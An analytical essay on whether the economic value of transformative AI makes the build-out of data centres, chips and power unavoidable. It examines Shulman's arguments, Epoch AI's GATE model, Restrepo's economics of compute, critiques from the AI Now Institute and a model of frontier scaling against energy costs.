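# Whether economic pull makes the infrastructure for transformative AI unavoidable

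## The argument in outline

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people now do. Nobody has built it, but the companies trying to do so expect to need an enormous amount of infrastructure: data centres full of specialised chips, factories to make the chips, and power stations to supply both. Some forecasters think transformative AI would be worth so much that firms and governments would build this infrastructure almost regardless of high prices, scarce electricity or local opposition. They attribute this to economic pull, the pressure that actual or expected profit puts on firms and governments to build what AI needs.

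Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave the main statement of the case in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) Many of the numbers come from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) and *AI in 2030* (September 2025), both by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Google DeepMind commissioned the second. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of jobs, state the case most boldly. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that barriers can only delay full automation, and they end with a recruiting pitch for their firm. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, calls inevitability a narrative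 that supports the industry's plans.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Transformative AI would be worth far more than it costs to run.
2. More compute (computing power, as a stock of chips or as the number of operations done) yields more of that value.
3. Someone will finance the building in time.
4. Electricity and chip supply respond to money.
5. No authority able to stop the building everywhere would choose to.

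The claim about value rests on Shulman's comparison of wages with electricity costs. Millions of American professionals earn $100 or more an hour. If chips could do the same work on the 20 watts a brain uses, he calculates, their electricity would cost a fraction of a cent an hour.

The argument also assumes that more compute will keep bringing in more revenue. If a clever enough program could do the world's work on a few machines, AI would be just as valuable but would need little infrastructure. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each doubling of compute has historically brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, or an increase of about 15 per cent. He forecasts that this will rise to at least a full doubling once machines can replace people across most tasks.

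Financing and supply can both delay a worthwhile project. A power plant can be worth its price over twenty years even if its developer can't find a lender this year. Builders can bid up the price of an electrical transformer without getting another one made by the date they need it. For chips, Shulman responds that AI labour would be so valuable that buyers could pay far more than they do now, enough for manufacturers to recover the cost of a factory much faster than usual.

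The last premise can hold even if people keep objecting. A county or a country may refuse a project, which then goes to a place that will accept it. Shulman calls such a place a regulatory haven and gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. On this view, refusal is effective only if it binds every plausible host, which in practice means an agreement among the great powers. He does not rule one out and thinks it could bring a significant slowdown, but he does not settle on odds, offering to argue over anything from 10 to 90 per cent.

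If each of the five premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is only about a third. Defenders would reject the assumption of independence, with some reason, because a large enough payoff would make lenders more patient, suppliers more ambitious and politicians more permissive. Epoch AI included a mild version of this dependence in its simulation of 2030. It guessed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data-centre power, because whoever invests heavily in one will probably invest in the other. But the same dependence would weaken the argument if forecasters have overestimated the payoff, since lenders, suppliers and politicians would then all be less accommodating.

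The argument also includes a motive that is not really economic: fear of a rival's military advantage, which Shulman regards as the most powerful obstacle to slowing down. A government with that fear might keep building even at a loss.

### What the data centres do

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the equipment to power and cool them. In training, its chips make a new AI model. They pass huge quantities of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, measure the error in the output, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeat this for weeks or months. Thousands of chips share the work and exchange results. Running the finished model is called inference. Every question a user asks requires a new calculation, so the cost of inference grows with use, while the cost of training comes before the model has any customers. Developers also run experiments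 to find out what to train next. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* describes AI's demand for power as split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. Epoch AI's 2025 report gives inference a larger share, 60 to 80 per cent of the compute used for inference and training combined. The split affects who pays, because companies can charge customers for inference today.

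The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. Gigawatts (GW) measure the power a site draws at any moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy it uses over a period. A site that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a convenient example. According to Epoch AI, its training took about 4×10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 72 days, or about 400 trillion operations per chip per second. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed up to 27 megawatts (0.027 GW), about what 23,000 American households use on average. Running at full power for all 72 days would have used a little under 0.05 TWh.

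Power demand grows more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI projected that a training run in 2030, if the trend continued, would take 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as many as Llama's, but only around 200 times the power, or 6 GW. It expected power to grow less because chips would be more efficient, arithmetic less precise and runs longer.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People who call this infrastructure unavoidable may mean that it is physically feasible, that it is profitable enough to be likely, or that it is impossible to prevent. Each claim depends on a different kind of evidence.

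In 2024, Epoch AI studied feasibility and concluded that training runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP will likely be possible by 2030. It said explicitly that whether developers attempt them depends on their willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, a question it mostly set aside. A year later, Epoch AI examined investment and called it the largest uncertainty in the growth of training compute. It listed a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might break, so its forecast is poor evidence that regulation cannot work.

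Suppose a developer wants to build a 1 GW data centre in a county, and the county hires an engineer to assess the plan. She reports that the site has enough water, that a gas pipeline runs close by, and that the utility could finish the connection by 2030 if the county grants the permits. At the hearing, a commissioner cites her report and says the data centre is coming anyway, so the county should bargain over the taxes. But the engineer assumed that the county would grant the permits, and the commissioner is treating that assumption as a finding.

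Her report doesn't cover profit either. If the centre must earn $3 billion a year to cover its costs and customers will pay only $2 billion, it won't be built, even with the pipeline. Showing that nobody could prevent it would require finding out whether another place would take the project after a refusal, at a cost the developer could bear, and whether any government with power over all those places would step in. The same mistake is easy to make with a chart of the world's compute, because extending the line smoothly to 2030 also assumes that the permits will be granted.

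The claim that something is "impossible to prevent" also needs a time frame. Barnett and colleagues accept that a society can delay a technology that offers overwhelming advantages, and deny only that it can forgo the technology altogether. They would see a fifteen-year moratorium, a temporary legal halt to permits or construction, as only a delay, but it would still mean fifteen years without a data centre for the people living beside the site.

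In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) draw a similar line among those who expect AI to transform society. "Weak" believers think the transformation is likely if present trends continue and the technology proves possible. "Strong" believers think it is certain, so they must also be certain of every assumption behind it: that machines can be intelligent at all, that the long-run pattern of history holds, and that technology keeps advancing exponentially. The paper is about the arrival of AGI, but anyone who calls the infrastructure inevitable must be certain of the same assumptions, and also that politics won't block the permits.

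### AI that earns and AI that investors expect

The pull can come from AI that already makes money. Customers pay for today's models, and the revenue pays for larger data centres, where developers train models that earn more. Epoch AI found that the revenues of the leading developers had been roughly tripling each year, a pace that would take them past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Developers could see evidence of value at every stage before committing to the next, without anyone having to believe in transformative AI.

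This modest argument supports only a modest conclusion, because companies build only as much infrastructure as their customers' money can support. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows about 2.5 times a year. If a developer's revenue just covers that cost in one year and then triples annually, revenue will be about twice the cost after four years. If revenue only doubles annually, the cost will be nearly two and a half times revenue. Epoch AI gives revenue growth as threefold in one passage and two- to threefold in another, so its range includes both outcomes.

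The other version relies on AI that does not exist yet. Investors might justify far larger sums under this version. In GATE, a simplified economic model that Epoch AI cites, the optimal level of AI investment reaches double-digit percentages of world output. Epoch AI also offered a rougher calculation, which assumes that people's consumption stays flat until the year automation arrives and is unlimited afterwards. With the future discounted at 2 per cent a year, people would give up about 26 per cent of their consumption every year to have automation in 20 years instead of 30. For the United States, that is nearly $5 trillion annually.

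Epoch AI's assumptions are aggressive, as it acknowledges. The more serious problem is that its calculation assumes a single "representative agent" who pays the whole cost and enjoys the whole benefit. A bank that lends to a data centre gets only interest, and shareholders get whatever profit competition leaves them. Spending the $5 trillion might therefore be wise for a society even if no one in it would find it worthwhile to lend the money.

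Another difficulty is that the AI that would repay the investment cannot exist until someone has paid for the data centres that train it, so no customer can try it and no lender can inspect it beforehand. Epoch AI's 2025 report estimates that the cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost around $200 billion, which would already be spent if the model disappointed.

The obvious solution is to build in steps, with each generation of models earning enough to make the next one credible. That works if the value arrives gradually, but Shulman's explanation of why each doubling of computing power has produced so little economic value gives some reason to worry that it might not. He argues that extra computing is worth little as long as machines can do only a small share of tasks, because the remaining tasks limit what they can add. If the large returns come only near the end, someone has to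 fund several expensive steps without proof that they will pay off. Companies and governments are investing despite this risk, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost $1 trillion is headed for data centres.

### Inevitability as a narrative

Once investors fund construction based on their expectations, beliefs about the future help shape that future. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was and raced to build it first. Doubt could also spread, and investors who stopped believing AGI was inevitable would withdraw their money.

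The AI Now Institute makes a political version of this criticism. It argues that the pursuit of scale "was a choice", one that kept control of the market with a handful of large firms. As evidence that other routes existed, it cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it says matched the leading American systems at a far smaller scale. It also argues that the build-out depends on government support. The US Department of Energy has picked sixteen federal sites for rapid data-centre construction, and households help to pay through taxes and electricity bills. In AI Now's view, the firms are also making themselves too big to fail. Seven technology companies now make up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares, so a collapse in AI would hurt nearly everyone with savings in the market.

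The point about public support is the strongest of these. Builders who need federal land, permits and subsidies depend on governments that can withhold them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop the process. The point about choice is weaker. AI Now itself reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek by saying that cheaper AI would bring exponentially more demand. The big firms kept spending. The industry as a whole may have had a choice, but if each company expected its rivals to keep scaling, none may have felt able to make that choice alone.

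The "too big to fail" prediction is also rather close to what Shulman and Mechanize expect. If pensions and public budgets come to depend on AI companies, governments will be reluctant to let the construction stop. AI Now disagrees with them about the cause. It attributes the momentum to subsidies, permits and procurement, all of which a government can still refuse, though it warns that each round of public investment locks in infrastructure that the public will still be paying for years later.

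## The value of automated work and the investment it could justify

Shulman's estimate of the value of automated work depends on long hours as well as high wages. A machine doesn't sleep, go to university or retire. He told 80,000 Hours that a machine working all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour would do close to a million dollars' worth of work (the exact figure is $876,000). A person working 2,000 hours at the same wage would earn $200,000, so about three-quarters of the machine's value comes from its extra hours.

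If the machine ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, it would use about 175 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year. At an assumed price of $0.10 per kWh, that would cost about $17.50.

Today's H100 chip draws up to 1,700 watts, 85 times as much power as a brain. Shulman thinks an H100 may already do about as much computation as a brain, but nobody has written the software that would let one H100 replace a lawyer. The number of chips needed to do a person's job is therefore a guess, and that number matters much more than the price of electricity.

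### Wages against the cost of chips

Suppose a program did allow one H100 to do a person's job. At $0.10 per kWh, the electricity would cost $0.17 an hour. For the chip itself, Epoch AI uses a purchase price of $30,000, while *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an Epoch AI economic model, uses about $40,000. A $30,000 chip that runs constantly for three years costs $1.14 an hour, before networking, a building, staff or interest. The table assumes $2 an hour for everything except electricity, a round number chosen for the example. Actual rental prices may differ.

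| Chips needed to replace one worker | Electricity per hour, at $0.10 per kWh | Total cost per hour | Total per hour if power costs $0.30 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.17 | $2.17 | $2.51 |
| 10 | $1.70 | $21.70 | $25.10 |
| 100 | $17.00 | $217 | $251 |

A machine that uses one or ten chips is far cheaper than a $100-an-hour professional, even if the price of power triples. If it needs a hundred chips, it costs more than the professional even with free electricity. Tripling the price of power turns a profit into a loss only if the job takes between about 40 and 46 chips.

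Most people earn much less than $100 an hour, though. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's labour income at about $50 trillion a year. Divided among 3.6 billion workers, that is about $14,000 each, or $7 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. Replacing the average worker with three chips would cost $6.51 an hour with the cheaper electricity and $7.53 with the more expensive. So electricity prices can determine whether automating low-paid work is profitable, even if they make no difference for a lawyer's work.

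Electricity would also make up a larger share of the cost if chips became cheaper without using less power. If the hardware cost $0.20 an hour instead of $2, electricity at $0.10 per kWh would be almost half the total. An operator with 100,000 chips would save about $300 million a year by choosing a site where electricity costs $0.10 per kWh over one where it costs $0.30, which is a good reason to pick the cheaper site even if the machines would make money at either.

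Idle time can cost more than power. The costs in the table hold only if the chips always have paying work. If their owner can sell only 2,000 hours a year, the hardware costs $8.76 per chip for each hour sold, and the ten chips that replace a $100-an-hour professional cost about $89 an hour.

*GATE* assumes that replacing a worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks, such as recognising printed characters, and 10²⁴ for the hardest. An H100 can do about 3×10²² FLOP in a year, so the hardest tasks would need about 32 of them, which would cost $69 an hour in total. That would be cheaper than the professional but ten times the average wage. The paper allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction, so the number of H100s could range from a third of one to more than 3,000.

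The cost should also fall over time. In GATE's default settings, hardware initially improves by 27.5 per cent a year and algorithms by 70 per cent. If both rates held, the $69 would drop to $7 in about three years.

### Why the price of machine work would fall

Shulman also applies the $100 wage to far more machines. He calculates that if people captured 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, everyone could have a million watts, enough to run the equivalent of 50,000 brains. He values their work at more than $50 billion a year per person at today's prices. For eight billion people, that comes to over three million times the world's present output.

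Nobody could pay those prices. A lawyer's hour costs $100 or more because lawyers are scarce, and it would cost much less if there were thousands of equally good ones for every client. Shulman describes how this happened to the people, called computers, whom companies once employed to do arithmetic by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but it isn't worth billions of times those people's wages, because more arithmetic was of limited use while everything else stayed the same.

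If machines could do every kind of work, they could expand everything together, and the price might not fall as far. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, works out where it would settle. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that people know how to do any job with enough compute and that the stock of compute keeps growing. The amount of a task that gets done, X, is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. Physical jobs are included, with Q covering the energy for the machinery as well. If customers prefer a human therapist, Restrepo gives therapy a high α, on the theory that a big enough team of tireless artificial experts would eventually win them over.

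He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Accessory work is not essential to growth, and his examples include fine dining, literature and possibly academic economics.

The number of people is limited, so at some point they can't supply enough bottleneck work, and compute has to be used for all of it. After that, adding compute expands every bottleneck task in proportion. Slightly simplified, total output Y becomes

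Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace the whole human workforce, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines now simply add to each other, and a worker earns what the compute needed to replace her would earn. Workers left with accessory jobs earn less than that.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers could each be replaced by 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $1. With 1,000 units of compute, output is $2,000 and wages make up half of it. With 99,000 units, output is $100,000, but each worker still earns $10, so wages are only 1 per cent of output.

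Wages stop growing in this model, but Restrepo shows that total wages end up higher than they were before AGI. If they were lower, people could form a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages there. Some individuals would still lose out, because the pay for a skill drops once machines take over the last task that requires it. Restrepo also acknowledges that the proof fails if the AI economy uses up a finite resource that people need for their work. Land might be such a resource and, for some years at least, so might electricity.

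If one chip can replace a $100-an-hour professional and many companies own such chips, competition will push the price of an hour's work towards $2.17. This matters to investors because customers keep the other $97.83, and the owner of the data centre earns little more than its costs.

Restrepo's model does support one part of the argument for economic pull. The price of compute falls towards a floor of A, so new compute remains useful however much already exists. In the long run, doubling compute doubles output, much as Shulman expects it to double the industry's revenue. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, though Restrepo finds no growth explosion unless compute explodes too.

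But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and his model leaves out the cost of chips. If an hour on a chip would eventually sell for $1.50 and cost $2.17 to provide, investors would stop building well before the economy reached his long-run state. That state is also a long way off. He estimates that all the world's computers together perform 10²¹ operations per second and that one brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so today's computers have the processing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 brains.

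### The price of an earlier arrival

Even if the price of machine work falls, a society might be willing to spend a great deal to get it sooner. In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI argues that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so it would be worth investing trillions to capture even a fraction of that. Epoch also estimates how much consumption people would give up to have automation ten years sooner, and shows the calculation in an appendix.

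The calculation treats life before automation as a loss that people want to end. Each year of consuming an amount c counts as −1/c, and a loss next year matters 2 per cent less than the same loss this year. Once automation arrives, consumption becomes infinite and the loss disappears. People should then be equally happy with consumption c₁ and a 20-year wait or consumption c₂ and a 30-year wait if

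c₁/c₂ = (1 − 0.98²¹) / (1 − 0.98³¹) ≈ 0.74

which means giving up 26 per cent.

Other reasonable assumptions change the answer but leave it large. If people discount the future by 5 per cent a year, they would give up 17 per cent of their consumption. At the original discount rate, they would give up 12 per cent to bring automation forward by only five years, from 30 years away to 25. In Epoch AI's later model, GATE, the value of extra consumption falls more slowly as people consume more, and using that assumption in the formula raises the sacrifice to 48 per cent.

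People would unsurprisingly pay a lot for infinite consumption, but it is less clear whether they can buy it. The formula gives the value of getting automation ten years sooner but not the cost, and it assumes that the money is certain to bring automation forward. If spending several trillion dollars a year on data centres sped up automation by only six months, or not at all, it would be a terrible deal.

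### How GATE works

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, also includes the costs. Epoch AI released it in March 2025, with an online version whose settings anyone can change.

The model starts with spending on chips and on research to improve chips and algorithms, which together produce what *GATE* calls effective compute. Halving the number of operations an algorithm needs doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips does. The model also assumes that adding chips gets more expensive the faster they are added.

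Some of the effective compute goes into training, and the rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do. Larger training runs can automate more tasks, starting from 10 per cent of those in the economy and reaching all of them at about 3×10³⁶ effective FLOP. That is roughly 16 million times the 2×10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030, although better algorithms would cover part of the gap. The threshold for full automation is very uncertain, and the paper's range is 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

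These workers join people and ordinary capital in producing the world's output:

Y = Z × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Here K is capital such as buildings and machinery, Z is the state of technology outside AI, which the model holds constant, and T is the combined amount of labour. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but the default version leaves it out. T comes from adding up the work done on every task i:

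T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ includes both people and digital workers if AI can do the task, and only people if it can't. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well more work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. GATE allows only negative values of ρ, for which no amount of one task can fully replace another. The further ρ is below zero, the more the scarcest tasks limit what all the tasks produce together.

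The default value of ρ is −0.65. The modellers based it on a study that estimated how easily the whole economy substitutes between inputs, converting the ends of its range, 0.45 and 0.87, into values of ρ and taking roughly the midpoint. This is a sensible starting point, but the study didn't examine an economy in which half of all tasks have unlimited machine labour and the other half have none, so ρ could be quite different in that case.

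Finally, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. The planner aims to maximise a typical household's long-term wellbeing and, in the default version, knows exactly how much compute each stage of automation will take.

According to Potlogea and Ho, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about half of what all the world's workers earn. In their analysis, world output grows by more than 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 per cent a year, begins when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks.

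The planner spends most of this money before AI has produced much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, explains that the expected gains from later automation are large enough to justify moving resources out of other kinds of capital years in advance. The expected payoff drives the spending, as in the argument for economic pull.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Economists' usual objection to such forecasts is the Baumol effect, named after William Baumol. It is the drag on total output from unautomated tasks that automated ones cannot replace. If software can design a house in a second but builders still take six months to build it, faster design doesn't produce many more houses.

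GATE includes this effect. Under its formula, if machines supplied unlimited labour for a share f of tasks while everyone stayed in their current job, the combined labour T could rise to at most (1 − f)^(1/ρ) times its present level. The table gives this limit for GATE's default and for both ends of the range Epoch AI lets users choose from.

| Share of tasks with unlimited machine labour | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −5 |
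|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 32 times | 2.9 times | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 100,000 times | 35 times | 1.6 times |

Automating 90 per cent of tasks creates enormous wealth if ρ is −0.2, but if ρ is −5 it increases labour by about 60 per cent, which is less than many countries' economies have grown in a generation.

In the default column, labour can rise to 1.7 times its present level when AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. Three years of 20 per cent annual growth would reach that limit, even if the stock of capital kept pace. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, the limit would be about 2.5 times, enough for five years. Growth continues in GATE because AI keeps taking over new tasks, and each one raises the limit. If automation stalled at 30 per cent, the world economy would boom once and then slow down.

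Potlogea and Ho reply that the Baumol effect is weaker than they expected before they built the model, and that much lower values of ρ typically don't prevent a large acceleration. They also added three obstacles to the model at once: developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors didn't know how far automation could go, and workers who lost their tasks never moved to others. World output still grew by 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Growth was still explosive around the point of full automation.

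The growth at 40 per cent automation is the better evidence, because people still do a lot of the work at that stage. The Baumol effect disappears at full automation, which Epoch AI's model reaches by assuming that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task. Restrepo likewise assumes that enough compute can do any job. Neither model will persuade someone who thinks some essential work will always need people, but they can use the table to calculate how much growth is possible if that work is never automated.

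A single, permanent value of ρ is also hard to defend, because people and machines may depend on each other differently as the machines improve. An AI that does a lawyer's routine paperwork makes her time more valuable, but a later version might supervise her or take her job. Users can rerun GATE with another ρ, but they can't see what happens if ρ changes during a run. The paper describes a similar weakness in the model, which uses a fixed list of tasks although automation might create new ones. New tasks could slow growth if they suited people, or have little effect if they suited machines.

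### The model and actual investment

GATE's planner would invest $25 trillion in 2025, roughly a quarter of everything the world produces in a year. That is about 125 times the roughly $200 billion that companies invested in compute in 2024, according to the paper's estimate.

Some of the added obstacles reduce the gap, but not by much. If developers see only a tenth of the true benefit of their research, the initial investment barely changes. If investors also believe there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, the initial investment falls from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, which would still be more than $16 trillion a year.

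Suppose investors put $25 trillion into chips, which in GATE lose 30 per cent of their value each year, and wanted a further 5 per cent as a return. They would need $8.75 trillion in revenue a year, more than a sixth of what workers worldwide now earn. AI would therefore have to do at least a sixth of all work at present wages, and considerably more once competition lowered the price.

Potlogea and Ho list many possible explanations for the gap. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily. They may also dislike uncertainty or follow each other. Robots for physical work could be expensive, or the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

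That may be right as a recommendation. But the claim that economic pull makes the infrastructure unavoidable is a prediction about what investors will do, and as a prediction of investment, GATE was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If investors haven't spent anything like the ideal amount in pursuit of a prize this large, the size of the prize isn't enough on its own to predict construction. Investors also have to believe in the prize and expect to receive a share, and the prospect of regulation can deter them before any government refuses a permit.

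Private companies may spend more than the planner's ideal. If each company thinks the winner will take most of the market, they may all build more than is useful in order to be first. The planner also doesn't count harms, such as accidents or weapons, that AI might cause to people who never bought it. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that these should be weighed against the benefits. A planner who counted them could want less investment than companies are already making.

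Epoch AI treats GATE's numbers as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. Its documentation warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best solution and recommends using the model to study general patterns. When it released the model, Epoch AI called the immediate investment of nearly $20 trillion a year unrealistic and attributed it to the assumption that AI can replace people without equipment such as robots. Potlogea and Ho consider the default prediction of 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

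They point out, however, that some critics find the model too aggressive and others find it too cautious. It leaves out both the time businesses take to adopt new technology and AI's contribution to research outside computing. Some AI researchers think that AI could improve its own software so quickly that the model is far too cautious. These omissions don't necessarily cancel out, and they could even have opposite effects on data centre construction, because AI that improved mainly through better software might need less new hardware to reach the same ability.

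Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is at the low end of the debate. According to Potlogea and Ho, he expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years. A simple calculation can give a number like that. If AI took over work that makes up 5 per cent of the economy and did it 30 per cent more cheaply, the saving would be 1.5 per cent of GDP.

Potlogea and Ho say they find confident scepticism hard to understand, because a standard economic model usually gave them a large acceleration. They think it unreasonable to put the chance of growth above 30 per cent a year before the end of the century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. But an economist who expects very little from AI in the next ten years need not rule out a great deal in the sixty-five years after that. Acemoglu's estimate conflicts more with GATE's early dates than with its long-run projections, and GATE's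 creators trust the early dates least.

Even the low estimate would justify a good deal of construction. The American economy produces about $25 trillion a year on Epoch AI's figures, and 2 per cent of that is $500 billion. If investors need 35 per cent of their capital back each year, as in the example above, $500 billion a year could support $1.4 trillion worth of chips and data centres. To justify the almost $1 trillion that the Carnegie Endowment reports is headed for data centres, AI companies would have to keep about 70 per cent of the benefit or earn the difference abroad.

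## Returns to additional computing power

Whether AI companies can earn sums like these depends on what they get for their compute. A larger training run first gives them a model that predicts text or other data with less error. The error falls approximately as a power law as compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. If error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would reduce it by 11 per cent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, calls scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though some simple ones have broken down.

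Developers can repay loans only with money from customers, and customers don't pay for a lower error rate as such. Suppose an AI does a job of 100 steps, and any mistake spoils the result. If it gets 2 per cent of steps wrong, it finishes 13 per cent of jobs correctly. Halving the error rate to 1 per cent raises the share of correct jobs to 37 per cent, and halving it again raises the share to 61 per cent. Someone translating a menu may be satisfied with the first of these models, but a customer who needs nine correct jobs out of ten would pay nothing for any of them, and then perhaps a great deal for one with an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

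OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, is an example of the difference. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its prices as 15 times those of the older GPT-4o for input text and 10 times for output text. Yet in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Customers also differ in how capable a model they need. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied what businesses bought through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. People used models close to the best available for programming, but mostly used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Models well below the top accounted for at least nine-tenths of all use, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). For many purposes,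 customers didn't seem to find the extra ability worth the extra price.

### From a fifth of a doubling to a whole one

Shulman estimates that each doubling of compute has raised the computer industry's revenue by a fifth of a doubling, so revenue grows roughly as compute to the power 0.2. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute, would only quadruple revenue. Each doubling also reduces revenue per unit of compute by 43 per cent.

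The industry could accept only 15 per cent more revenue from each doubling of compute because compute was getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, companies could double their compute every 20 months without spending more. If chip prices had not fallen, each doubling would have required twice the spending, which would have been ruinous at that rate of return.

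Shulman expects the fifth to rise as computers take on more kinds of work, since doubling a country's population can double its output. He told 80,000 Hours that computers have also had very little computing power compared with brains. Even 10 million new H100s, each doing one brain's worth of computation, would add only about 0.1 per cent to the world's eight billion human brains. Earlier computers were more like ant brains, so he isn't surprised that doubling their number didn't double the economy.

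He also responds to the objection that intelligence brings declining returns. He concedes that a trillion times the computing power might extend a local weather forecast by only a week or so, but his argument doesn't depend on better forecasts. Once AI is as able as a skilled person, more compute can run more copies of it. The copies will push down the price of their work, as Restrepo's model predicts, but they don't have to keep getting smarter.

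The fifth is a rough figure that Shulman offered in conversation, and the AI companies' recent experience looks very different. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to about 1.9 GW in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both rose roughly tenfold, so each doubling of capacity came with about a doubling of revenue. But newer chips do more calculation per watt. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) converts the same capacity into the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025, a 17-fold rise. By that measure, each doubling of computing power came with a 76 per cent increase in revenue.

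Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, who has an interest in persuading investors, says more compute would have brought in customers faster. That may be true, but revenue also pays for compute, so the two would rise together even if the extra revenue came from better products. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, while Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute only doubled between that quarter and the next. One young company's growth doesn't show what would happen if the whole industry doubled its compute, because some of its new customers may have switched from rivals.

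### When it pays to go to the frontier

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, turn the comparison between value and cost into a formula. Their main subject is whether AI will lead to more renewable energy, but to answer that they first have to work out how far a developer will go. The developer chooses a capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods can reach. Its profit is

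Π = θx^λ − c × k × x^(1+α)

Here θ is what customers would pay for the best model, k is the energy that model needs, and c is the price of energy. The exponents determine how quickly value and energy use rise with capability.

If λ ≥ 1 + α, value grows at least as fast as energy use. Gui and Dai call this market-led scaling. A developer that can make money at the frontier then goes all the way there, since stopping short would give up more revenue than it saved in energy. If λ < 1 + α, which they call resource-led scaling, energy use eventually catches up with value. Profit is highest at

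x* = (θλ / ((1+α)ck))^(1/(1+α−λ))

or at the frontier, if the formula gives a number above 1.

Gui and Dai estimate that 1 + α is 2.467. In their example based on the United States, λ is 3.46, and the best model is worth $109 billion and needs 326 TWh at $0.088 per kWh. A developer that stops at x = 0.5 earns $9.9 billion and pays $5.2 billion for energy, leaving a profit of $4.7 billion. The profit rises to $34 billion at x = 0.8 and $80 billion at the frontier. The price of electricity would have to nearly quadruple, reaching about $0.335 per kWh, before the best model lost money.

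In the European example, λ is only 1.98, the best model is worth $19 billion, and grid power costs $0.146 per kWh. The developer stops at x = 0.11 because going to the frontier would cost $45 billion. With unlimited renewable power at $0.065 per kWh, it would continue to x = 0.585. Cutting the power price by a little more than half would therefore raise its energy use about sixtyfold, from 1.4 TWh to 83 TWh.

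The other examples show why the exponents alone don't determine the answer. The last column gives the formulas' results for a developer with only grid power.

| Example | λ (compared with 2.467) | Value of the best model | Energy cost of the best model | Capability chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.46 | $109 billion | $29 billion | 1 |
| China | 3.19 | $34 billion | $42 billion | 0 |
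| European Union | 1.98 | $19 billion | $45 billion | 0.11 |
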